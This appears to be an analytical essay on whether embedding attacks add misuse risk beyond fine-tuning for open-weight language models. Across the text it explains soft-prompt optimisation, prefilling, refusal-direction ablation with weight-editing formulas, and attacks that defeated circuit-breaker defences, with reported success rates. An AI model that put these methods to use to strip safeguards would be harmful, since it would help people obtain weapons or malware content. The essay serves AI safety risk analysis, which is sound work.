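# Do embedding attacks add risk beyond fine-tuning for open-weight language models?

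## What someone holding the weights can change

A large language model continues text using what it has learned, which is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights of a hosted model stay on the operator's servers, and users reach the model only through an interface such as a chat window. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Developers usually train both kinds to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware, but researchers keep finding ways around the refusals. Some of these methods require only typed prompts, while others require access to the weights.

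Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights. It trains the model further, either changing those weights or training a small set of added weights called an adapter. Refusal ablation, often called abliteration, also requires access to the weights and removes the internal direction that carries refusal. An embedding attack leaves the weights unchanged and alters the vectors of numbers into which the model turns a request before processing it. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) argued early on in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that such attacks are a real threat to openly released models. But even a very effective attack may not make an open-weight release more dangerous, because the same attacker can already fine-tune the model and ablate its refusals.

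### One request, from text to answer

Suppose someone types "How do vaccines work?" into a model running on their own computer. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model processes the question with the formula M(E(T(x))), which reads from the inside out.

The text is x. The tokenizer, T, cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. E looks up each token in a table and returns its embedding, a vector of d numbers, where d is often in the thousands. A request of n tokens therefore becomes a d × n grid of numbers, and the rest of the model, M, receives only this grid. M, which Dubey and colleagues treat as a black box, is a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from those of the layer below. Researchers call these intermediate vectors activations. After the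 last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each token of the answer therefore depends on the request and the answer so far.

Someone who runs the model locally can step in at five places along this path.

| Place | What the attacker changes | Example | Can a text-only user do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
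| Text | The wording of the request | A string of odd tokens added to the end | Yes |
| Input vectors | The embeddings, after the table lookup | Optimised vectors or random noise | No |
| Activations | The vectors passing between layers | Blending in activations from a harmless request | No |
| Weights | The model itself | Fine-tuning, or cutting out particular neurons | No, unless the operator sells fine-tuning |
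| Start of the answer | The first tokens of the reply | Writing "Sure, here is" on the model's behalf | Only if the interface offers it |

These categories overlap a little. An attacker can apply refusal ablation to the activations while the model runs, or build it permanently into the weights. Attacks that search for a string of odd tokens usually need the weights for the search, but the result is ordinary text that anyone can paste into a chat window.

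The difference between the first two rows matters most here. Someone who types a prompt can only produce vectors that are in the lookup table, which has one per token, while someone who writes the vectors directly can put them anywhere in the space, including the large regions that correspond to no word. A short sequence of vectors optimised in this way is called a soft prompt, and it cannot be typed. Schwinn and colleagues give this as a reason why earlier work had mostly ignored embedding attacks, because researchers wanted attacks that would carry over to closed models, whose interfaces usually require natural language. They add that vectors tuned on one model do not transfer directly to another, because different models have different embedding spaces.

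Prefilling, the last row of the table, requires no optimisation. The attacker fixes the first k tokens of the answer, and the model generates the rest from token k + 1 (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*). Anyone running a model locally can do this.

Someone holding the weights also avoids the protections outside the model. Operators of hosted models commonly filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and ban accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can ship filters with an open-weight model, but users can trivially switch them off. A developer also can't take back a release. OpenAI reverted an April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.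 It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

### What refusal training does, and what it leaves behind

That leaves the safeguards inside the model, mainly refusal training. A model is first pretrained to predict text from a corpus of trillions of tokens. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Developers later train the model on harmful requests so that it will probably refuse them. This training can work without erasing the knowledge needed to comply, and it mostly seems to leave that knowledge in place.

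Struppek and colleagues attribute this weakness to the way training often raises the probability of refusal words immediately after a harmful request. If the answer already starts with a phrase of agreement, refusal words become unlikely because the model is continuing a text in which somebody has complied. They tried 23 ways of writing such openings, with five variants of each, on 179 harmful requests that focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For nearly all of the large recent models whose results they highlight, the share of requests on which at least one opening worked approached 100%. The lowest share was 75%, for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Two other language models graded the answers, so the results show that the answers looked like substantive help, but not that a chemist would find them correct. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal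 training had removed the content.

How easily refusal behaviour can be removed may depend on how developers train it. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) describes an experiment with harmless chemistry questions, in which researchers varied how many different openings the training refusals had. When the refusals began with the same few words, removing a single internal direction undid more of the refusal behaviour. More varied openings spread the behaviour over more directions and made the attack less effective. Better refusal training may therefore add some resistance, at least against that method. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes refusal training in general as "often easily reversible with access to the weights".

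If a developer filtered a subject out of the pretraining data well enough, getting past the model's refusals yields little, because the model lacks the knowledge.

### Added risk

If several methods can strip away a refusal, the success rate of one of them is a poor guide to how much danger it brings. The useful quantity is a difference. Take an attacker *a* with a budget *b* of money, time and computing power, and let H(*a*, *b*, S) be the greatest harm that this attacker can do when free to choose from a set of methods S. Then:

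added risk of embedding attacks = H(*a*, *b*, all methods) − H(*a*, *b*, all methods except embedding attacks)

The difference is never negative, since an attacker can always ignore a method. It is zero whenever another method achieves the same result within the same budget. It can vary between attackers, and it can later rise from zero if developers learn to block fine-tuning.

Suppose an attacker has a downloaded model, a rented graphics card, a list of 100 harmful requests, and enough time to try both an embedding attack and fine-tuning. The added risk is the number of requests for which the embedding attack gets a usable answer and fine-tuning doesn't. If both methods get usable answers to all 100, the embedding attack has a 100% success rate but the added risk is zero. Suppose instead that fine-tuning damages the model slightly and gets only 90 answers, while a much weaker embedding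 attack gets 40, including 4 of the 10 that fine-tuning missed. The added risk is then 4 requests, even though the embedding attack's success rate is only 40%.

An attack's success rate can be misleading when the model often complies without an attack. Dubey and colleagues tested six open-weight models on 100 harmful requests with no attack, making each request 20 times and counting it if any of the 20 answers was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 8% of requests and Mistral-7B to 99%, so an attack on Mistral-7B could add at most one percentage point on this measure. The optimised soft prompt they tested scored 70% on that model, which is worse than asking with no attack. Even the no-attack baseline is lenient, because the formula compares embedding attacks with everything else the attacker could do, which is a higher bar.

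Struppek and colleagues measure the share of requests on which at least one of the available methods succeeds, which is close to what the formula needs. Computing this share with and without embedding attacks would give an estimate of the added risk. The estimate would be rough, because the measure counts a recipe for a nerve agent and a rude message as one request each. The methods tested should also include combinations. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) stresses that someone with open weights can combine, adapt and search over attacks in ways that a hosted model does not permit. Including combinations could raise the estimate, if an embedding attack adds something only when combined with fine-tuning, or lower it, if a combination of other methods succeeds where only an embedding attack had seemed to.

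### Three attackers

Since the answer depends on who is attacking, it helps to keep three cases apart.

**A novice running a downloaded model** has a home computer, follows instructions and doesn't train anything. Instead of using an embedding attack, this person can usually download a model that somebody else has already altered. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Struppek and colleagues used a publicly available abliterated version of Gemma 3 27B to write most of their prefills, and note that this spares an attacker the work of abliterating a model. A home computer can also run fairly capable models. *Open-weight models*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier of AI performance within a year or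 less. Simple obstacles can still stop a novice, however, and AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* gives this as a reason to ship filters with a model even though anyone competent can remove them. An embedding attack adds risk from novices only if it comes as a ready-made tool and does something that the already altered models don't.

**A skilled team with computing power** can use every option in the table above. It can collect training data, fine-tune, check the results and try again. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make the process harder. If they are right, embedding attacks add almost no risk when the team has an unlimited budget, at least where refusal is the only obstacle. The remaining added risk comes from attacks that need fewer resources than fine-tuning,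 and from models that developers have deliberately made hard to fine-tune.

**A user of a hosted service** normally controls the text and little else. The server does the table lookup, so the user cannot supply vectors or run embedding attacks. Some operators do sell fine-tuning through their interface, and Casper and colleagues note that several studies have used such services to tamper with closed models. If the hosted model's weights are public, a user who finds the interface too restrictive can also download them and become one of the other two attackers.

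### How far behind the open models are

The stakes depend on how capable open-weight models are. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight model trailed closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch measured how much earlier closed models had reached the best open-weight model's level on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its previous analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

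Four months is a somewhat lenient figure, because Epoch counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and more recent data. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November.

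The lag looks longer for computer hacking, one of the main misuse concerns. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) gives 6 to 7 months for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

A short lag increases the risk from both embedding attacks and fine-tuning, because a more capable model can do more harm once its refusals are gone, whichever method removed them. The lag by itself is therefore not evidence that embedding attacks add risk beyond fine-tuning. Sometimes neither method is needed. When AISI ran its hacking tests on DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

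## The case that embedding attacks are a threat of their own

Anyone who can run an embedding attack could also fine-tune the model, but Schwinn and colleagues argue that the attack deserves attention anyway. Their 2023 paper lists harms an attacker can cause with a model on their own machine, without access to a closed model, such as producing instructions for malware, spreading misinformation and running bots that reply to real people on social media. An attacker who runs the model locally has no reason to limit the input to text. In the NeurIPS paper *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) compared embedding attacks directly with text attacks and with fine-tuning.

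Schwinn and colleagues propose judging attacks on open models by success rate, efficiency and utility. Success rate is the share of varied requests on which the attack gets past the safeguards, and efficiency is how fast someone can compute the attack. Utility is whether the resulting text is meaningful, which isn't guaranteed because the attacker's vectors could scramble the output. They claim that embedding attacks beat both text attacks and fine-tuning on all three.

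### Finding the vectors

Embedding attacks exploit the same weakness as prefilling, but the attacker searches for input vectors that make the model likely to produce the agreeing words itself, instead of writing them for the model. The attacker chooses a target opening, y, typically "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The target contains none of the harmful content meant to follow it.

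Let e = E(T(x)) be the grid of vectors for the request, and let v be a few extra vectors placed after it. The loss measures how unlikely the opening is:

L(M(e ‖ v), y) = − Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | e, v, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Here ‖ means "followed by", and p is the probability the model assigns to the j-th token of the opening, given everything before it. For a one-token opening with a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. If the probability rises to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1.

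The attack lowers the loss in small steps, each of which updates v:

v(t+1) = v(t) − α · sign(∇L(M(e ‖ v(t)), y))

The gradient, ∇L, gives the slope of the loss for every number in v. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every number moves by the same small amount, α, in whichever direction lowers the loss. If v held only the numbers 0.5 and −0.2, with slopes of 0.03 and −4, the update would change them to 0.5 − α and −0.2 + α. Schwinn and colleagues tried several update rules and found this one the most stable. In their 2023 experiments, the attack also worked without the sign function but needed about ten times as many steps. They put no limit on how far the vectors can move, whereas most attacks on image classifiers have to keep the change small.

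A search over text can't move in small steps like this, because a small step from one token's vector usually doesn't land on another token. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used text attack, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then has to run the model on candidates to see which help. GCG also changes tokens one at a time, while an embedding attack moves all its vectors at once.

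The drawback is that the result stays in vector form. Schwinn and colleagues found that replacing each optimised vector with the nearest real token ruins the attack. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes the same problem under the name "projection gap", and reports that a method designed to close it, by rounding to real tokens during the search, underperformed as a jailbreak. (An attacked model can write jailbreaks in ordinary text, which matters for hosted models.)

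An individual attack minimises the loss for one request, so the attacker has to repeat the search for every new request. A universal attack looks for a single v that works across N requests, by minimising the average loss:

(1/N) Σᵢ L(M(eᵢ ‖ v), yᵢ)

If the vectors also work on requests that were not in the search, the attacker can reuse them with almost no further effort. That makes the universal attack the most direct alternative to fine-tuning, which also takes effort once and then works on whatever the attacker asks.

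Researchers have since varied the method. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) adjusts the vectors of the request itself instead of adding new ones. Schwinn and colleagues had avoided this in the preprint of *Soft Prompt Threats* because they expected it to degrade the text. The newer method, however, kept answers on topic for the large majority of prompts. Dubey and colleagues add random noise instead of using optimisation.

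### The 2024 results

Schwinn and colleagues tested individual attacks on the standard requests of HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviours, and used the benchmark's own judge model to decide whether an answer was harmful. They compared their attack with four text attacks: GCG, which searches over tokens; AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm; PAIR, in which one language model rewrites prompts for another; and an adaptive attack, which needs a template written by hand for each model. Two of the models, which had an extra defence called circuit breaking, had no such template.

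| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B, circuit breaking | Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 65.5% | 61.0% | 7.5% | 23.3% | 0% | 1,332–1,405 s |
| AutoDAN | 89.5% | 93.0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 213–256 s |
| PAIR | 89.5% | 87.5% | 34.5% | 11.2% | 0% | 250–271 s |
| Adaptive | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | – | 1,996–2,216 s |
| Embedding | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.1–1.4 s |

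The embedding attack also reached a 100% success rate on Llama-3-70B, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time. For the universal version, Schwinn and colleagues optimised the vectors on half of the requests and tested them on the other half. The success rate on the unseen half was 91.6% for Llama 2, 97.5% for the circuit-breaking Mistral and 96.25% for the circuit-breaking Llama 3.

The two defended models did worse than plain Llama 2, but Schwinn and colleagues allowed the attack ten times as many steps on the defended models and started it from a hand-written sentence. We therefore can't use these results to rank the models by how well they resist the attack.

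The 1.2 seconds reported for Llama 2 probably covers only the wait for the first affirmative opening, not the whole procedure behind the 100%. An individual attack took nine steps on average to produce that opening. If those steps account for the 1.2 seconds, each took about 0.13 seconds. The full search ran more than 20 times as long, which would be nearly half a minute. That would still be far quicker than GCG's 22 minutes, so the claim that embedding attacks are faster than text attacks still holds.

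### Circuit breaking and the 20 checks

The circuit-breaking results are the most striking in the table because this defence was meant to stop a harmful answer even after an attacker had got past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained an adapter that changes the model's activations when it produces harmful text. On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the old and new activations, with negative values counted as zero. The loss reaches zero once the two are at right angles, when the model should no longer be able to continue as before. On harmless text, a separate loss penalises any distance between the old and new activations, to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. The harmful training texts are mostly answers without the requests that led to them, because a model that saw the request might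 refuse, leaving nothing to train the adapter on.

Zou and colleagues found in their own tests that circuit breaking cut the success rate of an embedding attack from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3. They also called the attack an "unrealistically strong threat model".

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, attacked the same two models again. A different update rule and a better starting point raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3. When they had the model generate an answer at 20 points during the search, and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, both rates rose to 100%. They checked 20 outputs by hand and found one that the judge model had wrongly marked as harmful. Among 20 that it had marked as harmless, three were harmful, so the judge doesn't seem to have inflated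 the result. Schwinn and Geisler agree that the attack is unrealistic against proprietary models, but think it is relevant to open ones. They had also expected the defence to fail, because earlier work in other fields suggested that unlimited attacks on continuous inputs should reach 100% success.

So about half of the final figure came from a better attack and most of the rest from counting over 20 answers. *Soft Prompt Threats* uses the same measure by default and calls it the cumulative attack success rate. If each answer had an independent chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 would be 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, which is 98.8% for p = 0.2. Real answers from one search aren't independent, but the measure clearly turns a moderate success rate into a near-perfect one. In the preprint, the success rate on Llama 2 was 68.5% if only the answer after the first affirmative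 opening counted, and 100% cumulatively. Schwinn and colleagues describe the 20 checks for their own attack but state only that they kept the original settings for the text attacks, so the table above may compare an attack given 20 chances with attacks given fewer.

Whether this is unfair depends on the attacker. Someone running a local model can easily generate 20 answers and keep the best, and has a reason to do so, because searching for too long can make the answers worse. In the preprint, universal vectors from the last step of the search did worse than those from earlier steps. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where the vectors fit the target opening so closely that the rest of the answer suffers. But the attacker also has to recognise the best answer, which is easy for an abusive message but hard for a chemical procedure, at least for a novice.

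Independent researchers haven't fully reproduced the 100% success rate. Dubey and colleagues also ran the soft-prompt attack 20 times per request on six other models, and its success rate averaged 81%.

### How much of this is prefilling?

The appendix of *Soft Prompt Threats* shows that Schwinn and colleagues tested an embedding attack by giving the model the request, the optimised vectors and the affirmative opening, then letting it continue from there. Because the model didn't have to produce the opening itself, the results measure the success of an embedding attack combined with prefilling.

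Prefilling alone might have worked nearly as well on models that had only refusal training. Zou and colleagues tested the two methods separately on such models. Prefilling succeeded on 95.0% of requests for Mistral and 84.9% for Llama 3, slightly higher than their embedding attack's rate on each model. We can therefore learn little about what the vectors contributed from a 100% success rate on such models.

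Against circuit breaking, however, prefilling alone scored only 4.9% on Mistral and 3.3% on Llama 3. Most of the embedding attack's success there must have come from the optimised vectors, even if repeated answers helped. This is the best evidence in the 2024 work that an embedding attack can succeed where a simpler method fails, although the simpler method was prefilling, not fine-tuning.

### Whether the answers are any use

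Schwinn and colleagues measured utility mainly by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. Answers under attack had lower perplexity than normal answers on all the models they tested, and they take this as a sign that the attack doesn't damage the text. (Their values are mostly below 1, which ordinary perplexity can't be, so they may be plotting something like its logarithm.)

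Low perplexity rules out pure gibberish but not repetition, because repetitive text is very predictable. In their 2023 paper, Schwinn and colleagues noticed that some answers produced under attack kept repeating the same phrase.

They also scored the answers for toxicity with an automatic classifier. The attack raised toxicity significantly on Llama 2 and Mistral but not on Vicuna, and on Llama 2 it raised toxicity more than fine-tuning did. They acknowledge that the classifier only picks up explicit content and often misses subtler cases. A calm, accurate guide to making a weapon could therefore score lower than a string of insults, so toxicity is a poor measure of danger.

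The sample answers in the appendix are more informative. Schwinn and colleagues drew them at random from answers with low perplexity and high toxicity, which they consider a good way to find harmful ones. When asked how to get away with killing someone, the model replies with generic remarks about committing fraud. Asked for an app for anonymous bullying, it writes something closer to an advertisement for one. It does write a threatening ransom email when asked. Three samples from a 7B model of 2023 are weak evidence, and a stronger model would presumably do better, but they show that an answer can be fluent and toxic without giving the attacker what they asked for.

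Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the answers were correct, or whether optimising for an affirmative opening makes the model invent more. They point out, fairly, that most work on such attacks doesn't check this either. But utility was one of their three criteria, and they measured it by fluency. They do have other evidence that attacked models can give correct answers, because the attack recovered facts that developers had tried to make a model forget. Those facts were short answers to quiz questions about Harry Potter, which are quite different from a long technical procedure.

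### The comparison with fine-tuning

The comparison with fine-tuning matters more for added risk than the comparison with text attacks. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for 50 steps on 100 harmful examples, using QLoRA, a memory-saving method that trains a small adapter on top of a compressed model. The fine-tuned model complied with 88.8% of the requests in the test half of HarmBench. A universal embedding attack, optimised on the other half, matched this after 9 steps and reached 91.6% after 20. Schwinn and colleagues also report that the attack needed significantly less memory, but their figure of 25% could mean a quarter less or a quarter as much.

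They also write that the attack needs no training data and no examples of toxic behaviour, but this is too strong for the universal attack, which they optimised on half of a set of harmful requests, each with its affirmative opening. The attacker still doesn't need any harmful answers, while fine-tuning of this kind learns from them. This saves some effort, though perhaps not much, since 100 examples were enough for the fine-tuning run.

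The preprint gives different figures for the universal attack, which matched fine-tuning after 30 steps and reached a 93.6% success rate after 90. The attack was optimised on a quarter of a different set of requests and tested on the rest, and an answer counted as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The success rate for fine-tuning is 88.8% in both versions, despite the different test set and scoring.

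The embedding attack's lead of 2.8 percentage points is small and may come from how the two methods were tested. If the default measure applied here too, the embedding attack had up to 20 chances per request. Schwinn and colleagues don't mention giving the fine-tuned model repeated attempts or an affirmative opening to continue from. Step counts are also a poor way to compare computation, because a fine-tuning step and a universal attack step require different amounts of it, and Schwinn and colleagues don't report how many seconds the fine-tuning took.

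The more serious problem is that there was only one fine-tuning run, on one model. Nothing suggests that 88.8% is the best fine-tuning can do, and an attacker could train for longer or use better data. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-tuning more fairly. It ran nine attacks, including several kinds of fine-tuning and the embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues, on 21 open-weight models, and tried 40 configurations for each pairing of attack and model. It kept only results in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so that an attack couldn't score well by ruining the model. The most severe attack was typically jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that also contain jailbreak tricks. Embedding attacks may still be quicker, but it is hard to argue that they generally succeed more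 often than fine-tuning done well.

### A cheaper route to the same answers

If the 2024 comparison holds exactly as published, the embedding attack succeeded on some requests where the one fine-tuned model failed. The attack succeeded on 91.6% of the test requests and fine-tuning failed on 11.2%, so the attack alone succeeded on between 2.8% and 11.2%. The lower figure applies if the attack succeeded on every request that fine-tuning did, and the higher figure applies if it succeeded on every request that fine-tuning missed.

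But the attacker could also use prefilling, refusal ablation, a second fine-tuning run with different data, or any combination of these. Each could work on some of the requests that the first run missed, so a gap of at most 11.2% could easily disappear.

The remaining advantage of embedding attacks is that they need fewer steps, less memory and fewer harmful examples, which matters only to an attacker who lacks the resources for the alternatives. Few attackers would be in that position here, because the alternative was a small job, 50 steps of adapter training on a 7B model. There could be more of them with much larger models, where memory is more likely to be the limit, but Schwinn and colleagues did not fine-tune Llama-3-70B for comparison.

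Embedding attacks would add a new harm only if they succeeded on a model, or a type of request, where an affordable amount of fine-tuning fails. In 2024, models with circuit breaking were the obvious place to look for such a case, since nearly every other attack had failed on them. But Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned only plain Llama 2, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning would also have failed on the defended models.

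## The case that they add little to fine-tuning and refusal ablation

To compute an embedding attack, an attacker needs a copy of the weights and a computer that can run the model and calculate gradients through it. Someone with both can usually change the weights too, and the changed model then complies with later requests without another search for an adversarial embedding. If changing the weights does everything an embedding attack does, embedding attacks add close to zero risk.

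Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) argued much the same about their own method, refusal ablation, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They wrote that people already knew fine-tuning could jailbreak open-weight models, so ablation "does not substantially alter the risk profile" of releasing weights, even if it makes jailbreaking slightly easier. Embedding attacks now face a stricter test because they have to add risk beyond what fine-tuning and ablation together already pose.

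The argument is stronger for ablation than for fine-tuning. Schwinn and colleagues found that fine-tuning needed more memory than an embedding attack, so a computer that can run the attack may not have enough memory for fine-tuning. Ablation needs no gradients, only the ability to run the model and edit its weights, so almost anyone who can run an embedding attack can ablate the model instead.

### Removing the refusal direction

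A language model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds its own result to it. Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction in this space that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. They ran each model on small sets of harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream just before the answer begins, and subtracted one average from the other:

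r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

Each layer and token position gives a different r. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, ablation removes the part of every activation x that lies along it:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

In two dimensions, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the part of x along r̂ has length 2. Subtracting 2r̂ = (1.2, 1.6) removes that part and leaves the part at right angles to r̂, x′ = (0.8, −0.6), unchanged.

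The attacker can make the same change permanently by editing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

The edited matrices can't write anything along r̂, so the edited model behaves exactly as the original does with ablation running, but it is an ordinary model file. When Arditi and colleagues instead added r to the activations on harmless instructions, the models began to refuse those too. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

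"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports tests on 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions before ablation and far fewer afterwards. For six of the models, the paper also gives attack success rates on 159 HarmBench requests, with and without the model's default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request).

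| Model | Ablation, with system prompt | Ablation, without system prompt | GCG, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | – |

Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, although Arditi and colleagues found that the wording doesn't fully explain the difference. Someone running the model locally can leave out the system prompt, so the figures without it are the relevant ones.

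Those figures are still well short of 100%. On Llama 2 7B, Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attack succeeded on every HarmBench request they tried, about 20 percentage points more than ablation. But Arditi and colleagues tested ablation with a single answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, while the embedding attack probably had up to 20 chances. Dubey and colleagues compared soft prompts, a type of embedding attack, with a later version of refusal ablation on six newer models, giving each method 20 runs per request. Ablation succeeded on an average of 93.7% of requests, and soft prompts on 81.0%. Soft prompts did better on only two of the six models, by one and two percentage points.

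Ablation also does little damage to a model's other abilities. Arditi and colleagues compared models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic before and after ablation. For the largest model in each of five families, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.5. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, all five lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

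Refusal ablation seems feasible even on very large models. Arditi and colleagues ablated a 70B model for less than $5 of computing. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) reports ablation experiments on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

### More than one direction

Refusal involves more than the single direction originally described. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets covered hate speech or help with crime, while others contained questions too vague to answer or requests for things the model couldn't do. In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction), and some pairs were almost at right angles.

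An attacker who ablates a direction computed from one kind of refusal may not remove the others. When Joad and colleagues ablated one direction at a time on a mixture of refused prompts, no direction removed more than 14.1% of the refusals in Gemma 2 or 39.1% in Llama 3. One direction removed 73.5% in Qwen, but most removed less than 10%. But in another of their tests, the direction computed from general safety requests suppressed most safety refusals, so the results depend a lot on the mix of prompts.

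The attacker can get around this problem by computing the direction from a wider range of prompts. A direction based on all 11 sets removed 81.1% of refusals in Gemma 2, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 87.1% in Qwen. An embedding attack might add something by getting past the remaining 13% to 31% of refusals, but some of those may have been to vague or impossible requests, which would be of no use to an attacker.

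Arditi and colleagues also found a sign that attacks on the input and attacks on the weights work through the same mechanism. They took a string of odd tokens that jailbreaks Qwen 1.8B and measured the signal along the refusal direction with and without it. Harmful requests normally produced a strong signal, even with random tokens added. Adding the jailbreak string cut the signal to about the level of harmless requests. The attention heads that contributed most to the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the string. The test covered one string of ordinary tokens on one small model, so it only suggests how the optimised vectors in embedding attacks might work. If they work the same way, an embedding attack suppresses the same signal that ablation removes, but only for one request.

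### Fine-tuning is cheap and can teach

Fine-tuning took little money or data even in 2023. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that ten harmful examples and a few dollars could undo the safety training of a commercial hosted model. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that one graphics card and less than $200 were enough to cut a 70B model's refusal rate to about 1%. The method has kept working on newer models, and a form of it was typically the most severe attack in the 2026 comparison by Hossain and colleagues.

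Unlike ablation and embedding attacks, fine-tuning can add skills and knowledge the model didn't have. Ablation clearly can't, because it only removes something from the model. It is less obvious that input vectors can't, but researchers had studied almost the same question for years before anyone used such vectors as an attack.

A universal embedding attack is very close to prompt tuning, a method for adapting a model to a task without changing its weights. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) describes a version in which a developer trains a short sequence of vectors, placed before every embedded input, to make the desired answers as likely as possible. The universal attack optimises its vectors in the same way, but puts them after the request and aims for an agreeable opening instead of a full answer. It is otherwise prompt tuning with a harmful goal, so it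 probably has the same limits.

### What a prefix cannot do

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived one such limit from the way attention works. In an attention layer, the model computes a new vector for each token as a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it can see. Suppose the weights on three words of a request are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An added vector in front of the request takes a share a of the total, and every original weight A shrinks by the same factor:

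A′ = A(1 − a)

If a = 0.5, the weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still counts twice as much as the second, whatever the added vector contains. The layer's output changes from t to

t′ = a·W_V s + (1 − a)·t

where W_V is one of the layer's fixed matrices. The added vector s can only pull the output towards the fixed point W_V s. Fine-tuning changes the matrices that produce the weights, so it can make the third word count most.

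Petrov and colleagues tested this on very small models. They trained one to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy, then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning, a stronger relative of prompt tuning that adds vectors at every layer, scored 0%. The model had learned to look for the smallest digits first, and no prefix could reverse that.

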